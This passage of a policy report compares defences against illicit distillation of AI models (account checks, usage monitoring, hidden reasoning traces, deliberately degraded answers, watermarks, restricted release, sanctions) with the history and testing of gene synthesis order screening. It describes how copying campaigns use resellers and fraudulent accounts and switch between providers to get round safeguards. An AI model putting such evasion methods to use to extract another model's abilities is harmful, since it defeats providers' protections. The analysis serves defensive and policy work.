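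A check applies to the person who opened the account, who may be reselling access. CNAS describes a Chinese reseller, CloseAI, that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients and lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary expenses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reseller gets $500 worth of answers from each account before the provider closes it, and pays $20 to replace it. Bans then add 4 per cent to the cost of the answers. If the provider closed each account after $50 worth, bans would add 40 per cent. Finding false accounts quickly therefore matters more than closing a large number of them.

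Honest customers give up some privacy and may wait longer for access. A regional ban also shuts out researchers and small businesses that never planned to train a competing model.

### Monitoring how customers use a model

Providers also look for patterns that suggest someone is collecting training data. CNAS groups these signs into four kinds: what the requests ask for, who sends them, where on the internet they come from, and how the account behaves over time. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the US agencies, in their September 2026 advisory, recommended watching for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription and for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

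Monitoring has sometimes worked. Anthropic used it to find MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. But a provider cannot take back answers it has already sold, and a campaign that collects only a thousand examples gives monitors little to detect.

Honest customers can look like imitators. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people also use each of the common distillation methods for harmless purposes, which makes illicit copying technically hard to detect. For instance, a university running a benchmark sends thousands of similar questions in a short time.

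Even an accurate detector would flag many honest customers, because imitators are rare. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts and 24,000 of them belong to imitators, about the number Anthropic reported. A detector that catches 95 per cent of imitators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other accounts would flag 22,800 imitators' accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent, that would still be about 10,000 honest accounts. The total number of accounts and the error rates are invented, but they show why a provider needs more than one suspicious sign before it acts.

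### Hidden reasoning traces

Providers can remove most of the text from which a student model could learn the teacher's method by showing customers only a summary or the final answer. In the s1 experiment, training on a thousand examples, collected while Google's model still showed its reasoning traces, nearly doubled a student's score on competition mathematics. That gain is a rough estimate of what hiding traces would prevent, and it is too high because it compares the student with the same model before this training, rather than with one trained only on the answers.

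Even if a provider hides the reasoning trace, an imitator can still use the final answers to filter data or grade a student model's attempts. Hiding the trace also does little to protect agents' work. An agent that edits files on a customer's computer has to send the edits there, so the customer sees each action even if the reasoning stays hidden. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly wanted this kind of material.

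The protection also matters less once an open-weight model is good at the same task, since anyone can read its traces. OpenThoughts, for example, needed only an open-weight teacher for its best dataset.

Hiding a model's reasoning trace makes mistakes harder for honest users to find. A programmer sees a faulty result but not the step where the reasoning went wrong, and a safety researcher cannot study how the model reached a harmful answer.

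### Answers altered to spoil them as training data

A provider can change its model's answers so that they still help a reader but a model trained on them learns less. The September advisory recommends this for accounts that a provider suspects of distillation. SecureWorld lists the suggested changes as shallower reasoning, different but correct routes to the same answer, and variations in style. The agencies advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about the changes, but not the account holder, who could then look for a way around them. Just Security reports that Anthropic is developing countermeasures within the model to make its outputs less useful for extraction.

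The copying experiments described earlier suggest that some changes to a model's outputs would hinder copying more than others. The s1 student learned well even though nearly half of its training traces reached a wrong answer, so inserting occasional mistakes may do little to prevent copying. Varying the reasoning that leads to an answer may not do much either, because the OpenThoughts students learned about as much from multiple solutions to the same question as from new questions.

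Making the reasoning that users see shallower looks like a more promising defense. A student model learned much more from the s1 examples, which were chosen partly for their long reasoning traces, than from random examples from the same pool. The s1 questions were also more varied, so the length of the traces may not explain the whole difference. None of these experiments tested deliberately altered traces, and changes designed to mislead a student could do more damage than ordinary mistakes.

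Secretly giving worse answers harms a wrongly suspected customer more than a ban does. A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal or switch to another company, but a customer who doesn't know the answers are worse may rely on them. The Next Web objects that the agencies are advising companies to degrade service for users without proof of wrongdoing. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user may reasonably wonder about the quality of their answers now that the advice is public. A provider could reduce the harm by altering answers only when several independent signs point to an imitator, but it would then miss more imitators.

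### Marks that survive into a student model

A provider can also put a statistical watermark in its model's text. At each position, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the provider's software slightly favours one half. Readers do not notice, but a student model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the same bias.

To test a suspect model, the provider collects n tokens of its text and counts how many fall in the favoured half. If that number is G, the usual test statistic is

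z = (G − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

A model that never saw marked text should give a z value near 0. If a student chooses the favoured half 51 per cent of the time, 40,000 tokens give z = 4, which chance alone would produce about once in 30,000 tests. If marked text made up only a small part of the training data and the preference shrank to 50.1 per cent, reaching the same z value would take 4 million tokens. These figures assume that tokens are independent. In real text they are not, so a real test would need more.

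A watermark cannot prevent copying, but it could help prove it afterwards, and it would be much better evidence than a student model giving its name as Claude. A provider would still need account records to prove who collected the text, because marked answers also end up on web pages and in public datasets. Maldonado argues in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that the government should support the development of better watermarks and detection methods.

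Watermarking makes a model's output slightly worse for users, but the effect varies by task. Most sentences allow several good choices for the next word, but a line of computer code may allow only one, and favouring a different one would introduce a mistake. A developer that innocently trained on web pages containing watermarked text might also be suspected of copying the model.

### Release to selected customers

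The surest way to prevent imitation through an API is not to sell general access to the model. Copying can begin within a day of a model going on general sale, as it did when MiniMax switched to a new version of Claude.

With a short list of approved customers, a provider can check each one and investigate unusual requests by hand. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview this way in April 2026. Chinese models would need 11 months to match it, according to a forecast by scaling01, but the forecast doesn't show how much of that delay would come from the restriction, because Mythos Preview was also unusually strong.

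Selective release harms honest users more than any other defence, because most of them cannot use the model at all. It also reduces the provider's income. Just Security points out that US developers spend billions on training and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API access. A developer that sells to very few customers protects its model from copying but gives up much of this revenue. Selective release therefore makes most sense for a model with a dangerous ability, such as advanced hacking, and is a poor way to protect ordinary commercial products.

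### What happened at Z.AI and Moonshot

The best evidence that the defences have some effect comes from the Reuters report of 26 November 2026 on delays at Z.AI and Moonshot. According to The Business Times, two people said Z.AI's GLM-5.5 was late, but only one blamed safeguards against distillation, and only in part. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that a person familiar with Moonshot also said safeguards had slowed its work. Similar accounts from two rival companies are more convincing than either would be alone.

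All of these sources are anonymous, and none said how much delay the safeguards had caused. Insiders may also find it easier to blame American companies than their own engineering. Neither Z.AI nor Moonshot immediately responded to Reuters.

The Reuters report also combines the effects of the safeguards and the new US chip rule. That rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly have caused much of the delay already visible that month. Reuters' source blames the rule only for a possible further delay.

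Moonshot forecasts that losing its overseas computing power could double the interval between its releases, which would put Kimi K4 in about mid-2027. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Because the forecast concerns only the loss of computing power, it supports chip controls but is not evidence of whether safeguards against copying work.

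GLM-5.5 may also be late for other reasons. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.AI built GLM-5.4, and Chinese developers have had trouble with hardware before. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 was significantly delayed because the company first tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips. GLM-5.5's delay may also have set Z.AI back less than the missed date suggests, because the company released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says that a new design lets that model match others with two to three trillion parameters.

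Moonshot's reaction is more informative than the delays. As OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, it began to distil from Google's and Meta's. This suggests that the defences worked well enough to make Moonshot change its plans, but that it could keep distilling by switching to other models. It had not given up easily on Claude. In September Anthropic linked Moonshot to more than 23 million exchanges with the model, up from 3.4 million in February.

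An imitator needs access to only one good model. If each of five comparable providers had an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping an imitator out, the chance that all five succeeded would be only 33 per cent. A provider that improves its defences may therefore mostly send the imitator to a competitor.

### Resellers, cloud companies and open-weight students

Resellers of unofficial access, which CNAS calls transfer stations, serve many customers besides imitators. Chinese programmers and researchers use them for everyday work with models they cannot buy directly. The leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites has completed over 50,000 transactions. These ordinary customers keep the trade profitable, so an imitator can use a network that already exists. The provider sees the reseller's account instead of the customer's, but it still receives the requests and can check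 them for suspicious content.

When a cloud company promises, as Amazon does, not to show customers' requests to the model's developer, the developer can't check those requests for signs of copying. Weakening that promise to catch imitators would harm customers with confidential documents, such as hospitals and law firms. Cloud companies also have less reason than developers to look for imitators, because they profit from offering many models, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

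Routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to one of many providers, know who their customers are but have no duty to tell the providers. IAPS, a US policy institute, notes in *AI Distillation Attacks* that commercial resellers earn more when they handle more requests, which gives them a reason to ignore copying.

Open-weight students are even harder to control, because others can copy from them without contacting the provider of the original closed model. They are also more convenient teachers in some ways, because anyone who runs one can read its reasoning traces and the probability it gives every token, both of which that provider probably withheld.

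A student model can pass on only what it has learned, though, which is usually only part of what its teacher could do. Developers who copy the student still have to wait for someone to copy the next frontier model. Defences that delay the first copy therefore delay later copies too, but one successful copying campaign can make the provider's other bans much less useful.

### What the US government has done and proposed

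No provider can see the whole trade, so the companies and several policy institutes have asked for government help. The main measures are at different stages.

| Measure | Purpose | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | share intelligence and coordinate defences | issued 23 April 2026 |
| H.R. 8283 | identify, list and punish foreign imitators | approved by a House committee on 22 April; no House floor vote recorded by early August |
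| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | let companies share warnings without antitrust risk | introduced in Congress by July |
| Advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI | advise companies on detection and response | published 8 September; not binding |

In NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy promises to share information about attacks with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren thinks these steps are reasonable but compares them to two decades of ineffective American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. He considers the memorandum's most serious omission to be chip controls, which he sees as the government's most effective tool.

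The office's director, Michael Kratsios, was more hopeful. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes him as saying that copiers build on "fragile foundations" and should have little confidence in their models as detection improves. Better detection can stop a copier from collecting new answers, but it doesn't undo the training of a model that is already finished. In June, President Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect frontier models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

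H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would go further. It would give the State Department 180 days to assess which foreign companies had extracted abilities from closed US models or run networks of fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of these companies, and the president could then freeze their assets. An interagency committee would also vote on whether to add those that continued these activities after the assessment to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology.

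The bill text dates from 15 April, before the committee approved it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost $35 million through 2031. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8283 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a bill tracker, still listed the bill at the committee stage in early August.

### Whether sanctions would deter imitators

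The argument for penalties begins with the imitator's costs. Technical defences make answers dearer and slower to collect, but an imitator that gets caught loses only some accounts. Just Security describes this as high expected benefit at near-zero expected cost, which no technical countermeasure can change. It proposes penalties in three steps:

1. Put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List.
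2. Declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which would let the president stop US cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and sanction individual staff and resellers.
3. Freeze the companies' assets and cut them off from the US financial system if they continue.

Z.AI's record is a reason to doubt the first step. The US government put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet the agencies accuse it of distilling US models that came out in 2026. According to CNAS, part of the problem is that the Commerce Department does not currently count API access to a model as a controlled item, so a listing may not stop a US company from answering a listed company's requests.

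This is only one case, and Z.AI could not have avoided its listing by refraining from distillation. The threat of a penalty might work better if a company could avoid the penalty by stopping distillation. Just Security therefore recommends that each step come with clear conditions for lifting it.

IAPS also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets, though IAPS admits that treating extracted abilities as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation. Maldonado is more sceptical. She says a model's outputs are not trade secrets and warns that Chinese companies with state support may treat sanctions as an ordinary business expense.

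Penalties could also hurt the United States if China retaliates. According to Just Security, the most serious likely retaliation is Chinese limits on exports of critical minerals, because the United States lacks meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Nobody has measured how much the copied answers contributed to Chinese models, so it is hard to say whether preventing the copying would be worth that risk.

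### Sharing warnings between competitors

Companies could see more of a copying campaign if they compared records, but they are cautious about doing so because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. The Stored Communications Act also makes them cautious, because it limits what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages.

CNAS proposes sharing account indicators and digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves. Technology companies already share fingerprints of terrorist material, so that one can recognise a file another has removed. Matching fingerprints at several AI providers would point to a coordinated campaign without revealing what customers wrote. The Frontier Model Forum has begun letting its members share information, but CNAS noted in June that xAI, a leading developer, was not a member.

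The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would allow good-faith sharing of this kind. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they give written notice first, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that abuse the exemption.

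Sharing warnings about false accounts is fairly easy to defend, because it reveals nothing about prices or plans. Agreements to delay releases are riskier. They could protect the public from a dangerous model, but also let a few large companies decide together when customers get better products. Google endorses the bill and would be among the companies it frees to cooperate.

### Investment, research and fair competition

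The economic case for intervention is that copying weakens the incentive to build frontier models. IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. If a competitor can copy the results and give them away, the developer may never earn that money back. The argument is sound in principle, but its importance depends on how many customers leave for the copies, and neither IAPS nor Just Security estimates lost sales.

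A rule that is too broad could harm researchers. Maldonado warns against accidentally criminalising standard academic benchmarking, and against limits that stop US developers from using distillation while foreign developers continue to use it.

H.R. 8283 partly addresses these concerns, since it exempts training that follows the provider's terms and applies only to foreign organisations. But the bill as introduced defines an "entity of concern" to include any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, not only those from China or Russia. Breaking a provider's ban on using outputs to train another model can be enough to count as an attack. A British university that trained a small research model on Claude's answers without permission could therefore meet the definition, even if it used its own name and paid full price.

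The bill would also let officials infer an imitator's purpose from the volume and pattern of its requests and from their focus on particular abilities, though requests from a large benchmark project can have the same features. The bill would not cover an American company that copied a rival's model, which gives some support to China's complaint about double standards.

Congress could avoid most of these problems by limiting the definition to false identities, stolen credentials and deliberate evasion of access limits. That would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described. If an openly identified researcher broke a contract, the researcher and the provider would settle the matter between themselves.

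## How gene synthesis became cheap and sellers began to screen orders

Like AI providers, companies that make DNA to order sell a product that nearly all customers use harmlessly and a few could misuse. They have had this problem for over two decades. Some began screening orders in the early 2000s, while the price of DNA was falling fast and no US law required them to.

### What a base of DNA costs

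DNA is a chain of units called bases. It normally has two matching strands, so sellers quote a price per base pair. Machines make short single strands, called oligonucleotides (oligos), and the seller joins many of them into a gene. A typical gene is about 1,500 base pairs long.

Around 2000, a finished gene cost several dollars or more per base pair. By 2011, individual customers could pay as little as $0.35, according to *Visual gene developer*, a paper on gene-design software. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) put the price at about $0.30, and *A Method for Multiplex Gene Synthesis Employing Error Correction Based on Expression* used $0.20 for 2015. In August 2026, the comparison website *Gene synthesis price, from the vendors' own pages* listed four sellers with a median price of $0.11 and a range of $0.07 to $0.15.

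| Year | Price per base pair | Price of a gene of 1,500 base pairs |
|---|---|---|
| about 2000 | several dollars | thousands of dollars |
| 2011 | $0.35 | $525 |
| 2014 | $0.30 | $450 |
| 2015 | $0.20 | $300 |
| 2026 | $0.11 | $165 |

Most of the fall in gene synthesis prices came before 2011. Prices were relatively stable by 2014, according to *Developments in the Tools and Methodologies of Synthetic Biology*. From 2011 to 2026, they fell by only about 7 per cent a year on average.

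These figures are rough, partly because sellers count differently. GenScript, which claimed to be the world's largest seller of genes, reported a price of $0.34 per base pair for 2014. In *On DNA and Transistors*, Rob Carlson, who has tracked DNA prices since the early 2000s, thought this was much too high. He suspected that GenScript had counted both strands, which would make the price $0.17 per base. Prices can also fall without the work becoming cheaper. Carlson (2022) writes that sellers have frequently charged less than their costs.

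The price of oligos doesn't include the work of joining them into genes. Carlson (2007), in *Updated, um, Carlson Curve for DNA Synthesis Productivity*, reported that finished genes cost about ten times as much as oligos. He guessed that assembly cost sellers five to eight times as much as the oligos.

A customer who buys a finished gene still needs laboratory skill to make a working virus, and people learn much of that skill by practice and cannot easily write it down. Jefferson and colleagues therefore challenge the idea that cheap DNA makes biological weapons easy to produce.

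### From poliovirus to a sellers' consortium

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the result did not surprise biologists, because experiments in 1981 had suggested it was possible. It changed the policy debate because the team needed only published sequence data and DNA from commercial suppliers. Eckard Wimmer, one of the scientists, called the study a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

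Blue Heron Biotech, a US company, was among the first sellers to screen orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test a program that compared orders with the DNA of pathogens and toxins controlled by US law. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that every seller screen its orders. He also wanted a central clearing house to look for related orders at different companies.

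A law passed in December 2004 gave sellers a more self-interested reason to organise. It made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a sentence of 25 years to life. It defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the related virus used in smallpox vaccine, and sellers feared that filling an ordinary order might be a felony.

In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to have a small piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The piece had 78 base pairs, compared with about 185,000 in the whole genome, and scientists had advised him on how to keep it safe. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on security practices and lobby for sensible regulation, but it depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In December a US government advisory board recommended common screening standards and suggested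 that federal research money go only to scientists who bought from sellers that met those standards.

By 2009 the companies disagreed about how much screening they could afford. A group of German sellers wanted human experts to examine matches. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest sellers, proposed comparing orders automatically with a continually updated list of worrying sequences, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many companies already screened better, and the two sellers dropped the plan within months. On 19 November 2009 they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol requires human review.

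### How a seller screens an order

A member of the consortium handles an order roughly as follows:

1. The seller asks for the customer's institution, address and contact details, and checks the customer's name against government lists.
2. Software compares the order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and toxins, and with a general collection such as GenBank, the US public database of DNA sequences. It also works out which proteins the DNA would produce and compares those.
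3. A human expert reviews every match to a possible pathogen or toxin, then accepts the order, asks for more checks on the customer, or rejects it.
4. If the order contains DNA from a regulated pathogen, the seller verifies the customer independently and asks what the DNA is for.
5. If doubts remain, the seller refuses the order and may report it. US guidance directs sellers to the nearest FBI coordinator for weapons of mass destruction.
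6. The seller keeps records of its checks for eight years, which is also how long US prosecutors have to bring charges under a law on biological agents.

The second step needs a rule for what counts as a match. US guidance from 2010 uses the "best match". Software compares each stretch of the order with known sequences and flags it if the closest match, by percentage of positions that agree, is from a regulated organism. For example, if 190 of 200 positions agree with a regulated bacterium (95 per cent) and 180 agree with a harmless relative (90 per cent), the software flags the order. It would not flag the order if both scored 95 per cent, because dangerous and harmless species share many ordinary genes.

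Human review is the expensive part of screening. Epstein and colleagues report that in 2020 sellers and others told the US government that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making oligos, because experts' time stayed expensive while DNA got cheaper. A hypothetical $50 review of a flagged gene would be about 10 per cent of the gene's price in 2011 and 30 per cent in 2026. A seller that skips the review can charge less than one that does it.

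Two non-profit projects, SecureDNA and IBBIS, now give away screening software. This makes comparing sequences cheaper, but the seller still has to find out who the customer is.

### From guidance to a condition of funding

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its first screening guidance in October 2010. It was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA. HHS left out oligos because it reasoned that pathogens were harder to build from them and that their makers would find screening harder to carry out. Oligos were the larger business, however. Carlson cites estimates of worldwide sales in 2014 of $241 million for oligos and $137 million for genes.

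A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a US research organisation, found that most sellers followed the guidance. It also noted that federally funded scientists made up a very large share of US customers, so sellers would have a strong reason to comply if the government required those scientists to buy only from sellers that screened. The government did not adopt that idea until 2024.

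The debate restarted in January 2018, when the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues published a method for making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not regulated, but it is closely related to smallpox, and scientists had thought it infeasible to synthesize viruses of this group. HHS held meetings that year about revising its guidance, then let the review lapse until August 2020.

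The revised guidance, which was still voluntary, came out in October 2023. It reduced the shortest stretch that sellers should check from 200 bases to 50, and it added RNA and single-stranded DNA. It also covered dangerous sequences from organisms that no law regulates, and benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

The first requirement came in April 2024, when the White House science office announced a screening framework under President Biden's executive order on AI (OSTP, 2024). Recipients of federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from sellers that screened. Sellers would declare their own compliance each year, and researchers could find these sellers through Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight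 of nucleic acid constructs*, sellers would check stretches of 200 bases from 26 April 2025 and stretches of 50 from October 2026.

Nine days after the first stage began, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. It was unclear which rules applied in the meantime. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice on a government website, stated only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Epstein and colleagues consider the framework rescinded and describe confusion among researchers about which rules to follow. Legis1 (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether OSTP had finished revising or replacing it.

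### The policy of November 2026

The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation. The policy still works through federal research funding, but sellers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both sellers and screening services.

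Sellers must send every order of 50 or more bases through a service NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers. A benchtop synthesiser may run only jobs that a verified service has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked.

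Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes effect in phases over 340 days, so it will apply in full from October 2027.

Biosecurity experts gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang 王方, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT criticised the policy for covering only federally funded scientists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed to the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back these machines, but does not require it.

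The policy directly covers about 23 to 30 per cent of the world market for synthetic DNA, if customers with federal funding make three-quarters of US purchases. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that roughly three-quarters of US customers receive such funding. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, put the US share of worldwide purchases at about 30 to 40 per cent.

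Mehta and Hopkins think US requirements could affect about half of global orders, because foreign sellers would have to comply to keep their American customers. That depends on sellers applying the same checks to everyone. NTI notes that the policy doesn't require them to screen orders from privately funded customers. A company that sells only to such customers has little reason to pay for screening.

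### Britain, the European Union and China

The UK government published guidance in October 2024 for sellers and users of synthetic DNA. Sellers should verify every customer's identity and ask for updated details every 18 months. Both groups should keep records of orders for dangerous sequences for at least three years. The guidance is voluntary and is not enforced.

The European Commission went further in December 2025 when it proposed the Biotech Act. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU would have to screen orders and check that customers who want dangerous sequences have a legitimate need, whoever pays for the research. National authorities would audit sellers, concentrating on the riskiest, and could fine them up to 5 per cent of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027.

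China is the largest market without national guidance on screening. Two major Chinese sellers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, take part in the IGSC and say they screen orders. The consortium therefore has some influence where no national rule exists, but a company that dislikes its protocol can stay out.

### The push for a law

American states tried to legislate before Congress did. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required sellers to be certified and fined those operating without certification up to $1,000 a day. A state technology association objected that sellers needed one federal rule instead of different rules in each state, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. In 2022, California passed a narrower law that requires its state university system to adopt guidance on buying from sellers with safeguards.

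The advocacy group ARI (2026) says the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 was the first bill in Congress to propose mandatory screening standards. It did not become law. The main bill since then is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening and say it proposes a concrete enforcement mechanism.

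S. 3741 would direct the Commerce Department to make sellers screen orders and customers. Epstein and colleagues write that the bill also covers companies selling benchtop synthesisers and would require Commerce to list dangerous sequences, with special attention to those that could create pandemic pathogens. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), NIST would run a test environment for biosecurity tools, and the government would review its existing biosecurity powers and begin to fill the gaps.

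Support widened in June, when two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organised an open letter to US legislators. The signatories listed in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

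In the letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), the signatories ask Congress to pass a law this session requiring screening and record-keeping. Records would let investigators trace a threat that got past screening, even if each order had looked harmless. The signatories call the evidence on how AI affects today's biological threats "genuinely mixed", but argue that the case for screening does not depend on it.

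Many of the signatories would gain from a duty to screen orders, or at least lose little. The duty would fall on DNA sellers, so it would cost AI companies almost nothing. Sellers that already screen would no longer have to compete with cheaper rivals that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large sellers can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, and that badly written rules could entrench the large sellers.

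By 12 November 2026, Congress had passed neither S. 3741 nor its House counterpart, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two and aim to get the result enacted early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce the combined version as a new bill.

### How far the rules lagged behind

The table below shows the number of calendar years between each event or price level and the rules that followed. The date for each price level is the date of the figure given earlier. Sellers may have reached that price sooner, which would make the true lag longer.

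| Measure | After poliovirus (2002) | After $0.35 a base pair (2011) | After $0.20 (2015) | After horsepox (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium's protocol, 2009 | 7 | – | – | – |
| First US guidance, 2010 | 8 | – | – | – |
| Revised US guidance, 2023 | 21 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Federal funding condition, 2025 | 23 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| New US policy in full, 2027 | 25 | 16 | 12 | 9 |

The early voluntary measures kept up with falling prices fairly well. Sellers agreed on a protocol at about the time genes became affordable for ordinary laboratories. Compulsory measures took much longer, and falling prices do not seem to have determined their timing. The US guidance stayed the same for 13 years while the price of a gene fell by more than half, and revision began in earnest only after the horsepox experiment.

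Political attention has grown since. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022, although their count includes letters, reports and bills that never passed. Supporters of screening still expect gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80 per cent of sellers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

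Much of the delay came after officials had a workable proposal. In December 2006, the US advisory board suggested making research funding conditional on screening, but no such condition took effect for more than 18 years.

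## How well gene synthesis screening performs when tested

Researchers can test screening by placing real orders and counting how many sellers ship, which covers a company's checks on both the DNA and the customer. They can also run dangerous sequences through screening software, which tests only the software. In the few published results, sellers did poorly and recently updated software did much better.

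### The 1918 influenza orders

The best-known test with real orders used the 1918 influenza virus, which killed over 50 million people. Two of Kevin Esvelt's graduate students at MIT ran it under FBI supervision, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024), Esvelt said the team had ordered parts of the virus's genome from 38 sellers and 36 had shipped them. The team received enough DNA to make the virus three times over.

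The sellers broke no law. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research partnership, points out that a piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself. A skilled person could still use it to rebuild a virus.

According to Epstein and colleagues, 12 of the companies that shipped belonged to the IGSC, the industry consortium whose members promise to screen. Of the 38 sellers tested, 36 shipped, so at most two IGSC members did not. Membership evidently gave little protection against these orders.

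The consortium called the study misleading. It said the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and its members had screened the customer and the DNA correctly. But Esvelt told the Senate that the person placing the orders had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments.

Both accounts could be true, since a seller may have trusted the link with MIT and checked nothing else. In that case, the test shows that sellers accepted a well-known name in place of proof that someone had approved the work, but not that a stranger would have received the DNA. Esvelt partly excuses the sellers because no authority tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. He founded the SecureDNA foundation, so he has an interest in the result.

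The results are also getting old. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus* quotes the team describing screening practices "employed in October of 2023". The US government published its stricter guidance that same month, so the test measured how sellers behaved before they could respond to the guidance.

### Later tests of sellers

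Other researchers have since tested sellers but kept the results secret. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* announced a test for 2024 and 2025 in which customers with different backgrounds would order DNA with different levels of risk. The test was designed to examine how sellers check customers and sequences, and how they follow up on doubtful orders.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, describes three unpublished studies. Its authors worked with EBRC on one and reviewed the evidence from the other two, which were carried out in 2023 and 2024. They conclude that screening across the industry is not good enough to stop a determined person, and that some sellers that claimed to screen under the 2024 US framework did not do it well enough.

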